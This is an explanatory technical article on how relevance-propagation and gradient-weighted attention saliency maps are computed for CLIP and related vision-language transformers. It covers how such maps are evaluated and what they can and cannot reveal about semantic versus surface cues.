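# What relevance-propagation saliency maps show about the cues that vision-language transformers use

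## CLIP, saliency maps and the question they are asked to settle

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a neural network that takes an image and a piece of text and returns a score for how well they match. OpenAI released it in 2021, and people have since used it to build image search, image classifiers and image generators. A saliency map is a heat map over a model's input that shows how much each region contributed to the output. For CLIP, the map highlights the parts of a photograph that raised its match score with a caption.

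Researchers often want a saliency map to show what kind of evidence the model relied on, as well as where in the image it was. For example, they may want to know whether CLIP matched a photograph to the word "banana" because it recognised the fruit or because much of the picture was yellow. Researchers have used published maps as evidence for both answers. Whether the maps can support either depends on how CLIP computes its similarity score and on what a map retains of that computation.

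### From an image and a caption to one number

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million images with their captions from the web. At each training step, the model scores every image in a large batch against every caption in it, and the training procedure adjusts both encoders so that true pairs score high and mismatched pairs score low. OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*, describes the task as finding which of 32,768 randomly sampled text snippets was paired with an image. The training data has no labels showing where an object is in the image, or that the object is the part that matters. The model can reduce its training error by using anything in the image that helps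 distinguish the right caption from the other 32,767, such as an animal, a colour or a stretch of water.

Some versions of CLIP have a convolutional image encoder, but most of the maps in dispute concern the versions with a vision transformer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this design. ViT-B/16, the version researchers use most in this work, cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into a 14-by-14 grid of squares, each 16 pixels on a side. A learned linear map turns each square's 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values into a vector, the patch token, and the encoder adds a learned vector for the square's position. It then puts a class token in front of the 196 patch tokens. The class token corresponds to no part of the image and starts out as the same vector for every image. All 197 tokens pass through 12 layers.

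Within a layer, self-attention moves information between tokens, and a small network then transforms each token on its own. Both add their result to the token and leave the old content in place. For self-attention, the layer computes three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. The product of one token's query with another token's key gives a raw match. A softmax function turns all the raw matches of one token into positive weights that sum to 1, and the token then receives the average of all the values under those weights. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, write it as

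$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad O = A \cdot V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and $d_h$ is the length of one key. The entry of $A$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the weight with which token $i$ draws on token $j$.

Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads, each with its own learned queries, keys and values. ViT-B/16 has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so a single photograph produces 144 attention matrices of 197 by 197 weights. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows a separate map for each head with the text "dog". The highlighted regions differ from head to head and are not limited to the dog.

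An attention weight depends only on queries and keys. The content it scales is in the value, and that content may raise the final score, lower it or leave it unchanged. The weights alone therefore don't explain the model's output, even though they look like a record of where its evidence came from. Chefer and colleagues make this objection and address it by weighting attention by gradients.

CLIP makes its image vector by applying a linear projection to the class token's final vector. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the final vectors of the 196 patch tokens are not used in the match. A patch can therefore influence the score only through information that reaches the class token, either directly or through other patches in earlier layers. By the upper layers, a patch token also contains information from other parts of the image. No value inside the model directly gives a patch's contribution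 to the score, and the methods for making maps differ in how they reconstruct it.

The text encoder is also a transformer. It splits the caption into words or pieces of words and adds a start marker and an end marker. Its attention is masked, so a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The end marker is the only token that can always draw on the whole caption, and its final vector becomes the text vector. One can make saliency maps over the words of a caption in much the same way as over the squares of an image.

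The two encoders exchange nothing until each has finished. CLIP's output is then the cosine of the angle between the image vector $F_I$ and the text vector $F_T$:

$$S(F_I, F_T) = \frac{F_I F_T^\top}{\|F_I\|\,\|F_T\|}$$

The maps explain this similarity score. The score can also be used to classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. One writes a sentence for each candidate label, such as "A photo of a dog." and "A photo of a cat.", scores the image against each sentence, and picks the label with the highest score. To get probabilities, one divides the scores by a learned constant, the temperature, and applies a softmax across the labels. In 2021 CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. It matched the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million labelled ImageNet images that ResNet-50 was trained on.

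A classification depends on the differences between scores, but a map for one caption explains only one score. Yellow pixels might raise the scores for "banana" and "lemon" by the same amount. They would then be highlighted on the banana map but have no effect on the choice between the two fruits.

### A map of one output

Every saliency map explains a particular model output. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) describe a photograph of several sheep in which an image classifier also found a cow. Their map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and they suggest that black sheep may have been scarce in the training data. A map for "sheep" on the same photograph looks different because it explains the classifier's score for a different class.

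CLIP's output is a similarity score between one image and one text. Zhao and colleagues made maps for a single photograph, changing only the word. With "holding", the map highlighted the area around the person's hands. With "standing", it highlighted the legs and some sticks in the background, which they guess the model treated as standing in the snow. Some older kinds of map cannot change in this way. CLIP's image encoder processes the photograph without access to the text, so its attention weights are the same whatever the text is. A map made from those weights, either raw or multiplied through the layers (attention rollout), is therefore the same for "dog" as for "frisbee". It describes how the encoder processes the image, but it cannot explain why the image matches a particular text.

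The maps are also coarser than they look in print. For ViT-B/16, a method of this kind produces 196 numbers, one per square. Software then interpolates them to the size of the photograph, which creates smooth contours such as the one around a dog's ear.

### Semantic cues, surface features and context

A semantic cue is evidence that lies in what an image depicts, such as an object, a person, an action or a scene. A surface feature is evidence that can be found without recognising anything, such as a colour, a texture or a statistic of the pixels. A photograph of a banana may score high with the text "banana" because the encoder has formed a representation of that kind of fruit, which is a semantic cue, or because a large area is yellow, which is a surface feature. The match may also come from the curve of the outline, which is harder to classify. A curve on its own is a surface feature,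 since a simple edge filter can find one, but shape is also a large part of how people recognise a banana.

The banana's kind, colour and shape all lie in the same pixels. A map assigns one number to each square, while the patch token for that square is a vector of 768 numbers that can carry all three kinds of information together. We would therefore expect heat on the banana whichever of the three the model uses. Reliance on shape might put more heat at the edge and reliance on colour more in the middle, and Zhao and colleagues draw conclusions of this sort about bananas, but the difference is hard to see with squares 16 pixels wide.

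Another kind of cue is context, which the image depicts but the text does not name. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes an image classifier that recognised boats by water and trains by rails. Such a classifier does well on a test set full of boats at sea but fails on a boat on a trailer. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, show a similar case in which CLIP correctly labels a photograph as a water ouzel, a bird, while their map highlights the surrounding water. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), the heat map for a fish classifier built on CLIP's image vectors highlights the face of a person in the picture rather than the fish.

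A boat detector that relies on context has a different fault from one that relies on colour. A model has to recognise water or a face, so context counts as semantic even though it is not the named entity. The two faults get confused because surface features can also lie outside the object. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a network that identified aeroplanes partly by the padding at the image borders, which was mostly a uniform blue in aeroplane pictures. Changing the padding strongly changed the network's output. Heat in the background may therefore reflect a recognised scene or only a patch of blue, just as heat on a banana may reflect the recognised fruit or only a patch of yellow.

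### Two kinds of test for a map

Researchers test heat maps for two properties to tell good ones from bad ones. Faithfulness is how well a map highlights the parts of the input that affect the model's output. Localisation is how well the highlighted area overlaps the object that people have marked.

The usual tests of faithfulness are deletion and insertion, which Petsiuk and colleagues proposed in their present form. Both rank the pixels from most to least salient. Deletion removes pixels in that order, reruns the model after each step and plots the output against the fraction removed. If the output depends on the top-ranked pixels, the curve drops early, so a small area under the curve is a good score. Insertion adds pixels in the same order to an empty or blurred canvas, so a large area is a good score.

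For CLIP, Zhao and colleagues changed 0.5% of the pixels at a time for 100 steps, until they had altered half the image. At each step they measured zero-shot accuracy on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, then averaged it over the steps to get the map's deletion or insertion result. They also ran a version for captions that removes or adds one word at a time.

The choice of replacement for missing pixels can affect the classifier's output. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that if pixels are revealed on a plain canvas and the revealed region happens to be oval, the classifier may return "balloon". They used a blurred canvas for insertion to reduce such artefacts. For deletion they used a constant value, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. Agarwal and colleagues replace deleted pixels with random noise.

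The two tests can also rank the same maps differently. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) notes that deletion tests the model on inputs close to the real image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary image far from it. Sharp maps tend to do well in deletion and spread-out maps in insertion. The results of Zhao and colleagues fit this pattern. CLIPSurgery, a method that highlights the whole object almost evenly, scored nearly the same as their own method in insertion (0.383 against 0.384) but clearly worse in deletion (0.312 against 0.246, where lower is better).

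The common test of localisation is the pointing game, from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. It looks at the single hottest point of the map. If that point lies on a marked instance of the named object, with a tolerance of 15 pixels, it is a hit, and otherwise a miss:

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{\#\mathrm{Hits}}{\#\mathrm{Hits} + \#\mathrm{Misses}}$$

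They compute this for each object category and average across categories. The game is easy when the object is large. Always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs, and 27.7% on the more crowded COCO images. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report results on a harder subset, in which the object covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category also appears.

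A high score in the pointing game does not make a map faithful. Petsiuk and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a classifier that recognises cars by the road. A correct map would highlight the road, but it would count as a miss in the pointing game. Zhang and colleagues list as a failure a map for "sink" that highlights the faucet, since the two often occur together, but the map was right if the classifier did rely on the faucet. Measurements on CLIP also show that the two properties can rank methods differently. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, CLIPSurgery hit the object in 58% of images and MaskCLIP in only 40%, yet MaskCLIP had the better deletion score (0.285 against 0.312, where lower is better).

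Deletion is the more relevant of the two tests for finding what drives the score, but it does not separate the cues either. Removing the banana's pixels removes the fruit, its yellow colour and its curved shape together. Telling these cues apart requires an intervention, which is a controlled change to one cue that keeps the others, such as recolouring the banana.

### Three views of the maps

Some researchers think the maps show that models rely on entities and meaning. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023), for example, presents relevance maps that cover every counted object as evidence that a retrained CLIP attends to what the caption names. Others think the maps show reliance on colour, single words and context, citing heat on a yellow patch or on the water around a bird. A third group considers the maps weak evidence for either view, for two reasons. A heat map leaves out most of the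 causal chain from input to output, as Lapuschkin and colleagues acknowledge, and researchers mostly evaluate such explanations unsystematically, as Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025) found in their review *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*.

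## How gradient-weighted attention becomes a relevance map

A common way to make a relevance map for CLIP is to use a formula that Chefer and colleagues published in 2021. It multiplies each attention weight by a gradient, sets negative products to zero and accumulates the rest across layers. Two older kinds of map use only the attention weights, and their weaknesses explain why the formula includes a gradient.

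### Raw attention and attention rollout

A raw attention map is the class token's row of the last layer's attention matrices, averaged over the heads. The weights take little compute to obtain, but in ViT-B/16 they apply to patch tokens that 11 earlier layers have mixed together.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout as a way to trace the weights back to the input. Their starting point is that a layer adds the result of attention to the old token. If $V_l$ stands for the tokens that enter layer $l$ and $W_l$ for the layer's attention matrix, averaged over heads, then

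$$V_{l+1} = V_l + W_l V_l = (W_l + I)\,V_l$$

where the identity matrix $I$ stands for the content that each token keeps. They rescale the sum so that every row adds up to 1, and multiply the matrices of successive layers:

$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad \tilde{A}_l = A_l\,\tilde{A}_{l-1}$$

Each entry of $\tilde{A}_l$ sums the contributions of all paths from one input token to one token in layer $l$, and each path contributes the product of the weights along it. If the class token takes 0.3 of its content from a dog token, and the dog token took 0.2 of its own from a grass token one layer earlier, that path adds 0.06 to the class token's entry for the grass token.

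Abnar and Zuidema tested this on language. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural, as after "the key to the cabinets". For 2,000 sentences, they blanked out one word at a time, measured how much the probability of the right answer changed, and compared those changes with the attention weights. In the top layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. The gain is large, but the model is tiny and one word usually decides the answer in this task. On DistilBERT, a pretrained language model used here for sentiment analysis, they compared the weights with input gradients instead, and the top-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. Abnar and Zuidema urge caution about reading the weights, because the method rests on many simplifying assumptions.

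They also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the maximum flow from each input token. It did about as well as rollout in the top layer (0.70). But the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, and Chefer and colleagues found it too slow for large evaluations.

None of these methods uses the model's output, so their maps are the same for every class or caption. Attention weights are also never negative, so rollout treats a token that counted against the answer just like one that counted for it. Chefer, Gur and Wolf made both objections in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* and observed that rollout often highlights irrelevant tokens as a result.

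### Adding the gradient

Their first remedy, which they later called Transformer attribution, combines two signals for every attention weight. One is the gradient of the chosen output with respect to that weight. The other is a relevance score from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of rules that hand the output score back through the network layer by layer. For each block $b$ of the transformer the method computes

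$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)})^+\big], \qquad C = \bar{A}^{(1)} \cdot \bar{A}^{(2)} \cdots \bar{A}^{(B)}$$

Here $\nabla A^{(b)}$ holds the gradients, $R^{(b)}$ holds the LRP relevance of the attention weights, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, the plus sign sets negative entries to zero, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ is the mean over heads. Block 1 is the one closest to the output. The product has the same form as rollout, with gradient-weighted relevance in place of plain attention.

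LRP needs a custom version of every layer in the network, which makes it laborious to apply to a new model. Later in 2021 Chefer and colleagues dropped it and put the attention weights themselves in its place:

$$\bar{A} = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\big], \qquad \nabla A = \frac{\partial y_t}{\partial A}$$

where $y_t$ is the output to explain. This is gradient-weighted attention. A relevance matrix $R$ starts as the identity, because at the input each token contains only itself. Then, from the first layer to the last,

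$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

Since $R + \bar{A}R = (I + \bar{A})R$, the final $R$ is again a product of one matrix per layer. Its class token row has one entry for each square, and those entries make up the map.

If one attention weight changes by a small amount, the output changes by about that amount times the gradient. Multiplying the gradient by the whole weight therefore estimates how far the output would fall if that weight were set to zero and the others stayed the same. The supplement to *LeGrad* (2025), a later method that takes gradients from every layer, starts from the same first-order approximation. The approximation is reliable only for small changes, so it can be inaccurate when the weight removed is large, such as 0.6.

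The gradient also accounts for differences between attention heads, some of which affect the output much more than others. A head with little effect has gradients close to zero and adds almost nothing to $\bar{A}$, whereas a plain average would weight every head equally.

### A worked example

A toy model has three tokens, which are the class token [CLS], a patch that shows a dog and a patch that shows grass. The text is "a dog", and the last layer has two heads. The map uses only the class token's row.

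| Class token's row in the last layer | [CLS] | Dog | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1, attention | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Head 1, gradient | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Head 1, product with negatives at zero | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Head 2, attention | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Head 2, gradient | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Head 2, product with negatives at zero | 0 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Mean raw attention | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Gradient-weighted attention, $\bar{A}$ | 0 | 0.16 | 0.035 |

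The raw attention map gives the grass a higher value than the dog, 0.45 to 0.35, because head 2 puts most of its weight on the grass. But head 2 has little effect on the score, and in head 1 attention to the grass lowers the score. Gradient-weighted attention therefore gives the dog the higher value, 0.16 to 0.035.

Now add an earlier layer. Suppose that in its $\bar{A}$ the dog's row is (0, 0.1, 0.3), the grass's row is (0, 0.2, 0.1) and the class token's row is all zeros. The dog token has therefore drawn on the grass. After this layer $R$ is the identity plus these rows, and the last layer's update gives

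$$\text{dog: } 0.16 \times 1.1 + 0.035 \times 0.2 = 0.183$$
$$\text{grass: } 0.16 \times 0.3 + 0.035 \times 1.1 = 0.0865$$

The dog's square still gets more relevance than the grass, but by a factor of about 2 instead of 4.6. Part of the information that the class token took from the dog's square had come from the grass, and the longer calculation credits that part to the grass. The choice of starting layer changes the map even though the model, the image and the text are the same.

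Using more layers also makes the map depend on the scale of the output. CLIP code usually takes the gradient of the logit, which is the cosine similarity multiplied by a learned factor (about 100 in OpenAI's released models). *Generic Attention-model Explainability* (2022), an online walk-through of the method, shows logits of 22.7 for "a bald man" and 16.1 for "a rocket in space" on the same image, which correspond to cosine similarities of roughly 0.23 and 0.16.

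In a one-layer map, the factor of 100 scales every entry equally, so their relative values stay the same. With two layers, the direct contributions grow 100-fold and the products of two layers grow 10,000-fold. If the toy gradients above were for the cosine, switching to the logit would give 246 for the dog and 518.5 for the grass, which would put the grass ahead of the dog instead of behind it.

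This happens because each $\bar{A}$ already estimates an effect on the final output. The earlier layer's gradient includes the later step from the dog token to the class token, so the multiplication counts that step twice. The result is at best a useful ranking, and its entries do not add up to the score. How much this distorts real maps depends on the size of CLIP's gradients, so we can't determine it from invented numbers.

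### Cross-attention, and why CLIP needs only one rule

Chefer and colleagues designed the method mainly for models that mix image and text inside the network, such as LXMERT, which answers questions about pictures. In cross-attention, the queries come from one set of tokens and the keys and values from another, so a word's token can take information directly from a region of the image. For these models, the method keeps four relevance matrices. $R^{tt}$ and $R^{ii}$ track relevance within the text and within the image, and both start as the identity matrix. $R^{ti}$ tracks the relevance of image tokens to text tokens and $R^{it}$ the reverse, and both start at zero.

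Write $s$ for the tokens that a layer updates and $q$ for the other set. A self-attention layer passes on both what the tokens of $s$ hold from each other and what they already hold from $q$:

$$R^{ss} \leftarrow R^{ss} + \bar{A}R^{ss}, \qquad R^{sq} \leftarrow R^{sq} + \bar{A}R^{sq}$$

A cross-attention layer brings in new content from $q$. By then the tokens on both sides have mixed with their neighbours, and the rule takes this into account:

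$$R^{sq} \leftarrow R^{sq} + (\bar{R}^{ss})^\top \bar{A}\,\bar{R}^{qq}, \qquad R^{ss} \leftarrow R^{ss} + \bar{A}R^{qs}$$

The second of these updates covers content that started in $s$, passed into $q$ in an earlier layer and now returns to $s$. $\bar{R}$ is a normalised version of $R$, obtained by subtracting the identity, scaling each row of the remainder to sum to 1, and adding the identity back. Without this step, the context that a token has gathered would count for very little next to the 1 that stands for the token itself, because products of attention and gradients tend to be small.

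VisualBERT puts the words and image regions into one sequence and uses self-attention throughout, so it needs only a single $R$ and none of the extra rules.

CLIP needs only the self-attention rule because its two encoders run separately, so $R^{ti}$ and $R^{it}$ would stay at zero. The method applies $R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$ separately in the image encoder and the text encoder. The image map comes from the class token's row, and the text map from the end marker's row, because those two tokens supply the vectors that CLIP compares.

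The text can therefore affect the image map only through the gradient $\nabla A$. A square that received almost no attention in any head stays dark whatever the caption, unless its gradient is very large.

The colours on the finished picture don't show the size of the effect. One CLIP script on Hugging Face rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, so a caption that hardly fits the photograph gets a map as vivid as one that fits well. Zilliz's *Source code for towhee.models.visualization.clip_visualization* (2022) divides the word scores by their sum, so they show each word's share of the total but not how much the words mattered overall.

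### The usual CLIP map covers one layer

As Chefer and colleagues wrote it, the rule updates $R$ at every attention layer, but most published CLIP code does not do this. In the code from Zilliz, the default starting layer is 11 for both encoders. Layers are numbered from zero and the code skips those below the starting layer, so it uses only the last layer of a 12-layer encoder. InterpretDL, a package for PaddlePaddle, has the same defaults. A widely linked CLIP demo by three University of Amsterdam students, with code on Hugging Face, has a slider for the starting layer that runs from 0 to 11 and is set to 11. If the user picks the larger ViT-L/14, the slider moves to 23, again the last layer. The 2022 walk-through also selects the last layer.

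With one layer, $R$ becomes $I + \bar{A}$, and the class token's entries for the squares are those of the last layer's $\bar{A}$. The usual CLIP map is therefore the class token's gradient-weighted attention in the last layer, with no propagation across layers. The description of a copy of the Amsterdam demo on Hugging Face calls the method "Gradient-weighted Attention Rollout", although the default setting performs no rollout. The description also warns users that such maps only estimate the model's behaviour.

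The default is common but not universal. The Hugging Face script with the stretched colours uses all 12 layers of ViT-B/32. Zilliz's default starting layer is 11 (counting from 0) for every model, so it would include 13 of the 24 layers in ViT-L/14. Two people can therefore run "the Chefer method" on the same photograph and caption and get different maps, and readers can't tell which kind a paper shows unless it gives the starting layer.

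For ordinary vision transformers, InterpretDL starts at layer 3 and averages the attention and the gradients over the heads before multiplying them. In the toy example, that order gives the dog 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.1225. The grass gets 0.45 × −0.2, which is negative and becomes zero, compared with 0.035 under the published formula.

On an ordinary classifier, a relevance map made from a single layer seems to lose little if that layer is near the output. Chefer and colleagues tested Transformer attribution on ViT-Base using only the block closest to the output. When they masked the most relevant pixels first, the area under the accuracy curve was 18.01, compared with 17.03 for the full method, where lower is better. The overlap with hand-drawn object outlines fell from 61.95% to 59.93%. Using a single block near the input gave much worse results, with an area of 27.33 and an overlap of 39.06%.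 These results suggest that the one-layer default for CLIP is reasonable, but they don't test it, because they come from a classifier trained on labelled data and from the version of the method that uses LRP.

The bigger problem is that a one-layer map doesn't show where the content originated. Heat on a bird shows that the class token read useful content from the bird's squares in the last layer, but some of that content may have come from the surrounding water through earlier layers, as the grass reached the dog token in the example. The map therefore can't establish whether CLIP relied on the bird or its surroundings.

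Including all the layers is the obvious repair, but the way the rule adds them up is open to question. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation*, object that it gives the relevance a token already had and the relevance that attention brings in a fixed, equal standing, when one may matter much more than the other. They replace the update with

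$$R \leftarrow \alpha R + \beta\,\bar{A}R, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

and set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in each layer from the tokens' own values and gradients before and after attention. They also scale each row of $\bar{A}$ to sum to 1, which removes the dependence on the units of the output. In their illustration, from layer 4 of a CLIP image encoder, equal weighting scatters the heat over separate spots and their weighting gathers it. Huang and colleagues report better results than the original rule in tests that remove tokens. They ran those tests on a model of their own, which feeds the outputs of frozen CLIP encoders into further layers that answer questions or write captions. The maps explain the answers and captions of that model and not CLIP's similarity score.

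### What the formula leaves out

Value vectors carry the content that attention moves, but they do not appear in $\bar{A}$ as a separate factor. They do affect the gradient. A head's output for token $i$ is $o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}v_j$, so

$$\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial A_{ij}} = v_j \cdot \frac{\partial y_t}{\partial o_i}$$

The gradient is large when the value $v_j$ points in a direction that raises the output, so gradient-weighted attention can distinguish helpful tokens from unhelpful ones where raw attention cannot. But it discards the value's content. In ViT-B/16, a value has 64 numbers per head, and the dot product reduces them to one, adding together any contributions from "yellow" and "banana".

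The formula also takes the attention weights as given. Queries and keys determine where a head attends, but $R$ does not record what shaped those queries and keys. Suppose a head attends to a small bird only because the class token has already picked up signs of water. The last-layer map will assign relevance to the bird's squares for the content read there, but it will assign no relevance to the water for its role in directing attention to them.

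The update to $R$ leaves out feed-forward layers, the small networks that transform each token on its own, so it treats a token as the same before and after such a layer. This is reasonable for location, because a feed-forward layer moves no information between squares. But the layer can change what a token represents. If a layer combined a yellow colour and a curved edge into something like "banana", the map would not show the change.

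Some evidence suggests that this matters less in CLIP than one might expect. According to appliedAI's *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-based Decomposition*, a summary of work by Gandelsman and colleagues, replacing the contributions of all the feed-forward layers with their averages lowers zero-shot accuracy only slightly. But this result covers only what these layers add directly to the image vector. They also change the tokens that later attention layers take as input, and the result doesn't measure that indirect effect.

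The formula sets negative products to zero, which removes negative evidence from the map. In the toy example, the grass contributes −0.1 through head 1 and +0.07 through head 2, an average of −0.015, so on balance it lowers the dog score. The map still gives it +0.035, because the formula clips each head's values before averaging, so the negative contribution can't cancel the positive one. A region can therefore show some heat even if it lowered the score overall. A dark region may have had no effect, or it may have counted heavily against the caption.

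### The tests of 2021

Chefer and colleagues first tested Transformer attribution on ViT-Base, an ImageNet classifier, using the 50,000 validation images. They masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels and measured the area under the accuracy curve. They masked the most relevant pixels first in one version, called the deletion test, and the least relevant first in another. In the second version, accuracy should stay high for longer if the map is good. They then repeated the test with gradient-weighted attention.

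| Map for the predicted class | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Grad-CAM on the last attention layer | 34.06 | 41.52 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 50.49 |
| Transformer attribution | 17.03 | 54.16 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 17.32 | 54.61 |

Grad-CAM is an older method that weights a layer's features by gradients, and partial LRP uses relevance only to average the heads of the last layer. Leaving out LRP made little difference, as gradient-weighted attention did slightly worse on one measure and slightly better on the other. Its results improved to 16.72 and 55.67 when Chefer and colleagues made the maps for the true label instead of the predicted one, which suggests that the maps respond to the class. Rollout did surprisingly well for a method that cannot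 depend on the class. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, so a map of whatever stands out will often cover the pixels that decide the label.

The test with hand-drawn outlines measured localisation on 4,276 ImageNet images from 445 categories. Transformer attribution correctly classified 79.70% of pixels as object or background, compared with 73.54% for rollout.

For models that combine image and text, Chefer and colleagues took 10,000 random questions from the validation set of VQA, a collection of questions about photographs. They removed either image tokens or question tokens step by step, in order of relevance, and measured how often the model still answered correctly. On LXMERT, removing the most relevant image regions first gave an area under the accuracy curve of 51.10 for gradient-weighted attention, 52.75 for Transformer attribution and 54.17 for raw attention. Removing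 the least relevant first gave 63.24, 61.46 and 61.34 for the same three methods.

These gaps are small, partly because LXMERT can answer many questions without the image, so its accuracy never gets near zero. The methods differ more when question words are removed. With the least relevant words removed first, the area under the curve was 48.70 for gradient-weighted attention, 48.24 for Transformer attribution and only 32.05 for rollout. The versions with and without LRP also gave very similar results on VisualBERT.

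The new method had its largest advantage on DETR, a model that detects objects and draws boxes around them. Chefer and colleagues turned the relevance map for each detected object into an outline and compared it with outlines drawn by people on 5,000 COCO photographs. Average precision, a standard score for such outlines, was 13.1 for the new method, 7.2 for Transformer attribution, 5.6 for raw attention and 0.1 for rollout.

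Chefer and colleagues got these numbers by making the standard COCO evaluation easier. It normally accepts an outline only if it overlaps the true one by at least 50%, but they lowered this to 20% and left out small objects. They note that with a stricter threshold, the older methods did barely better than chance and theirs only two to three times better than chance. Much of their method's advantage also comes from the rules for cross-attention, which CLIP doesn't need. In a version that replaced the old $R$ at each step instead of adding to it, precision dropped from 13.1 to 0.1.

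None of these tests involved CLIP. Chefer and colleagues cite it in their introduction as an example of what image-text models can do, but their experiments cover VisualBERT, LXMERT, DETR and a plain vision transformer. The README of their code, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, lists a separate notebook for CLIP, but its instructions for reproducing the results cover only VisualBERT, LXMERT and DETR.

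Researchers nevertheless began using the method on CLIP. In *No Token Left Behind*, Paiss, Chefer and Wolf added an explanation-based term to the loss for CLIP-guided classification and image generation so that the similarity score would reflect more of the words in a prompt. However, *gScoreCAM* (2022) describes the visualisation methods for vision transformers as either inapplicable to CLIP's transformers or poor at explaining them, and focuses on CLIP's convolutional versions instead.

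## Relevance rules that conserve the score, and methods made for CLIP

Gradient-weighted attention ranks the squares of an image, but its values do not add up to CLIP's score. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) aims to divide the score among the squares so that their shares sum to the whole. Attention makes this division hard to define, and researchers disagree about the right rule. A separate problem, specific to CLIP, is that many of its maps highlight the background instead of the object that the text names.

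### How LRP divides a score

LRP, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts at the output and works back to the input one layer at a time. At the output, the relevance equals the score. Each layer then hands on all the relevance it received:

$$\sum_i R_i^{(l-1)} = \sum_j R_j^{(l)} = f(x)$$

Here $R_j^{(l)}$ is the relevance of neuron $j$ in layer $l$, and $f(x)$ is the score. This property is called conservation. According to *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), it is appealing because one can relate the size of every relevance value to the original output.

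For a linear layer, the usual choice is the ε-rule. If neuron $j$ computes $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$, then input $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

Each input gets relevance in proportion to what it added to the neuron. For example, suppose a neuron has two inputs, $x_1 = 2$ with weight 3 and $x_2 = 1$ with weight −1. The inputs add 6 and −1, so the output is 5. If that output is the score, $x_1$ gets a relevance of 6 and $x_2$ gets −1. Setting $x_1$ to zero would lower the output by 6, so in this simple case the relevance also equals the effect of removing the input. With a bias of 1, the output would be 6, the inputs would still get 6 and −1, and the remaining 1 would stay with the bias.

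The small constant ε matters when contributions nearly cancel. If the inputs add 6 and −5.9, the neuron's output is only 0.1, and without ε a relevance of 1 would be split into shares of 60 and −59. An ε of 0.1 halves both shares but loses part of the relevance.

The share of −1 in the first example is evidence against the output. Gradient-weighted attention would have set it to zero.

Rules that conserve the same score can produce different maps. A rule that gave each of ViT-B/16's 196 squares 1/196 of the score would conserve it perfectly without explaining anything. Sensible rules also produce different maps. The γ-rule gives extra weight to positive connections. With γ = 0.25, the contribution of 6 in the example counts as 7.5, and the shares become 5.77 and −0.77. They still sum to 5, but the negative share has shrunk by almost a quarter. Achtibat and colleagues use the γ-rule for vision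 transformers, where the ε-rule gives noisy maps, and keep the ε-rule for language models, where they saw no such noise.

### Why attention is hard

The weights of a linear layer are the same for every image. An attention head computes $O = AV$, where both the attention weights $A$ and the values $V$ depend on the image. A rule therefore has to divide relevance between two factors of a product. There is no obvious proportion, because setting either factor to zero removes the whole result, as it would in 2 × 3 = 6.

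Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out what goes wrong if one ignores this and uses gradient × input, a simple method that multiplies each input by its gradient. For 2 × 3 it assigns 6 to each factor, which makes 12, twice the output. For a whole attention head, under the simplifying assumption that tokens and raw matches average to zero, they derive

$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q, x)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

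where $x$ are the tokens that the head draws on, $x'$ the tokens that supply the queries, $y$ the outputs and $q$ the raw matches. Relevance is conserved only if the last term is zero. It usually won't be, because a token's match depends on its content.

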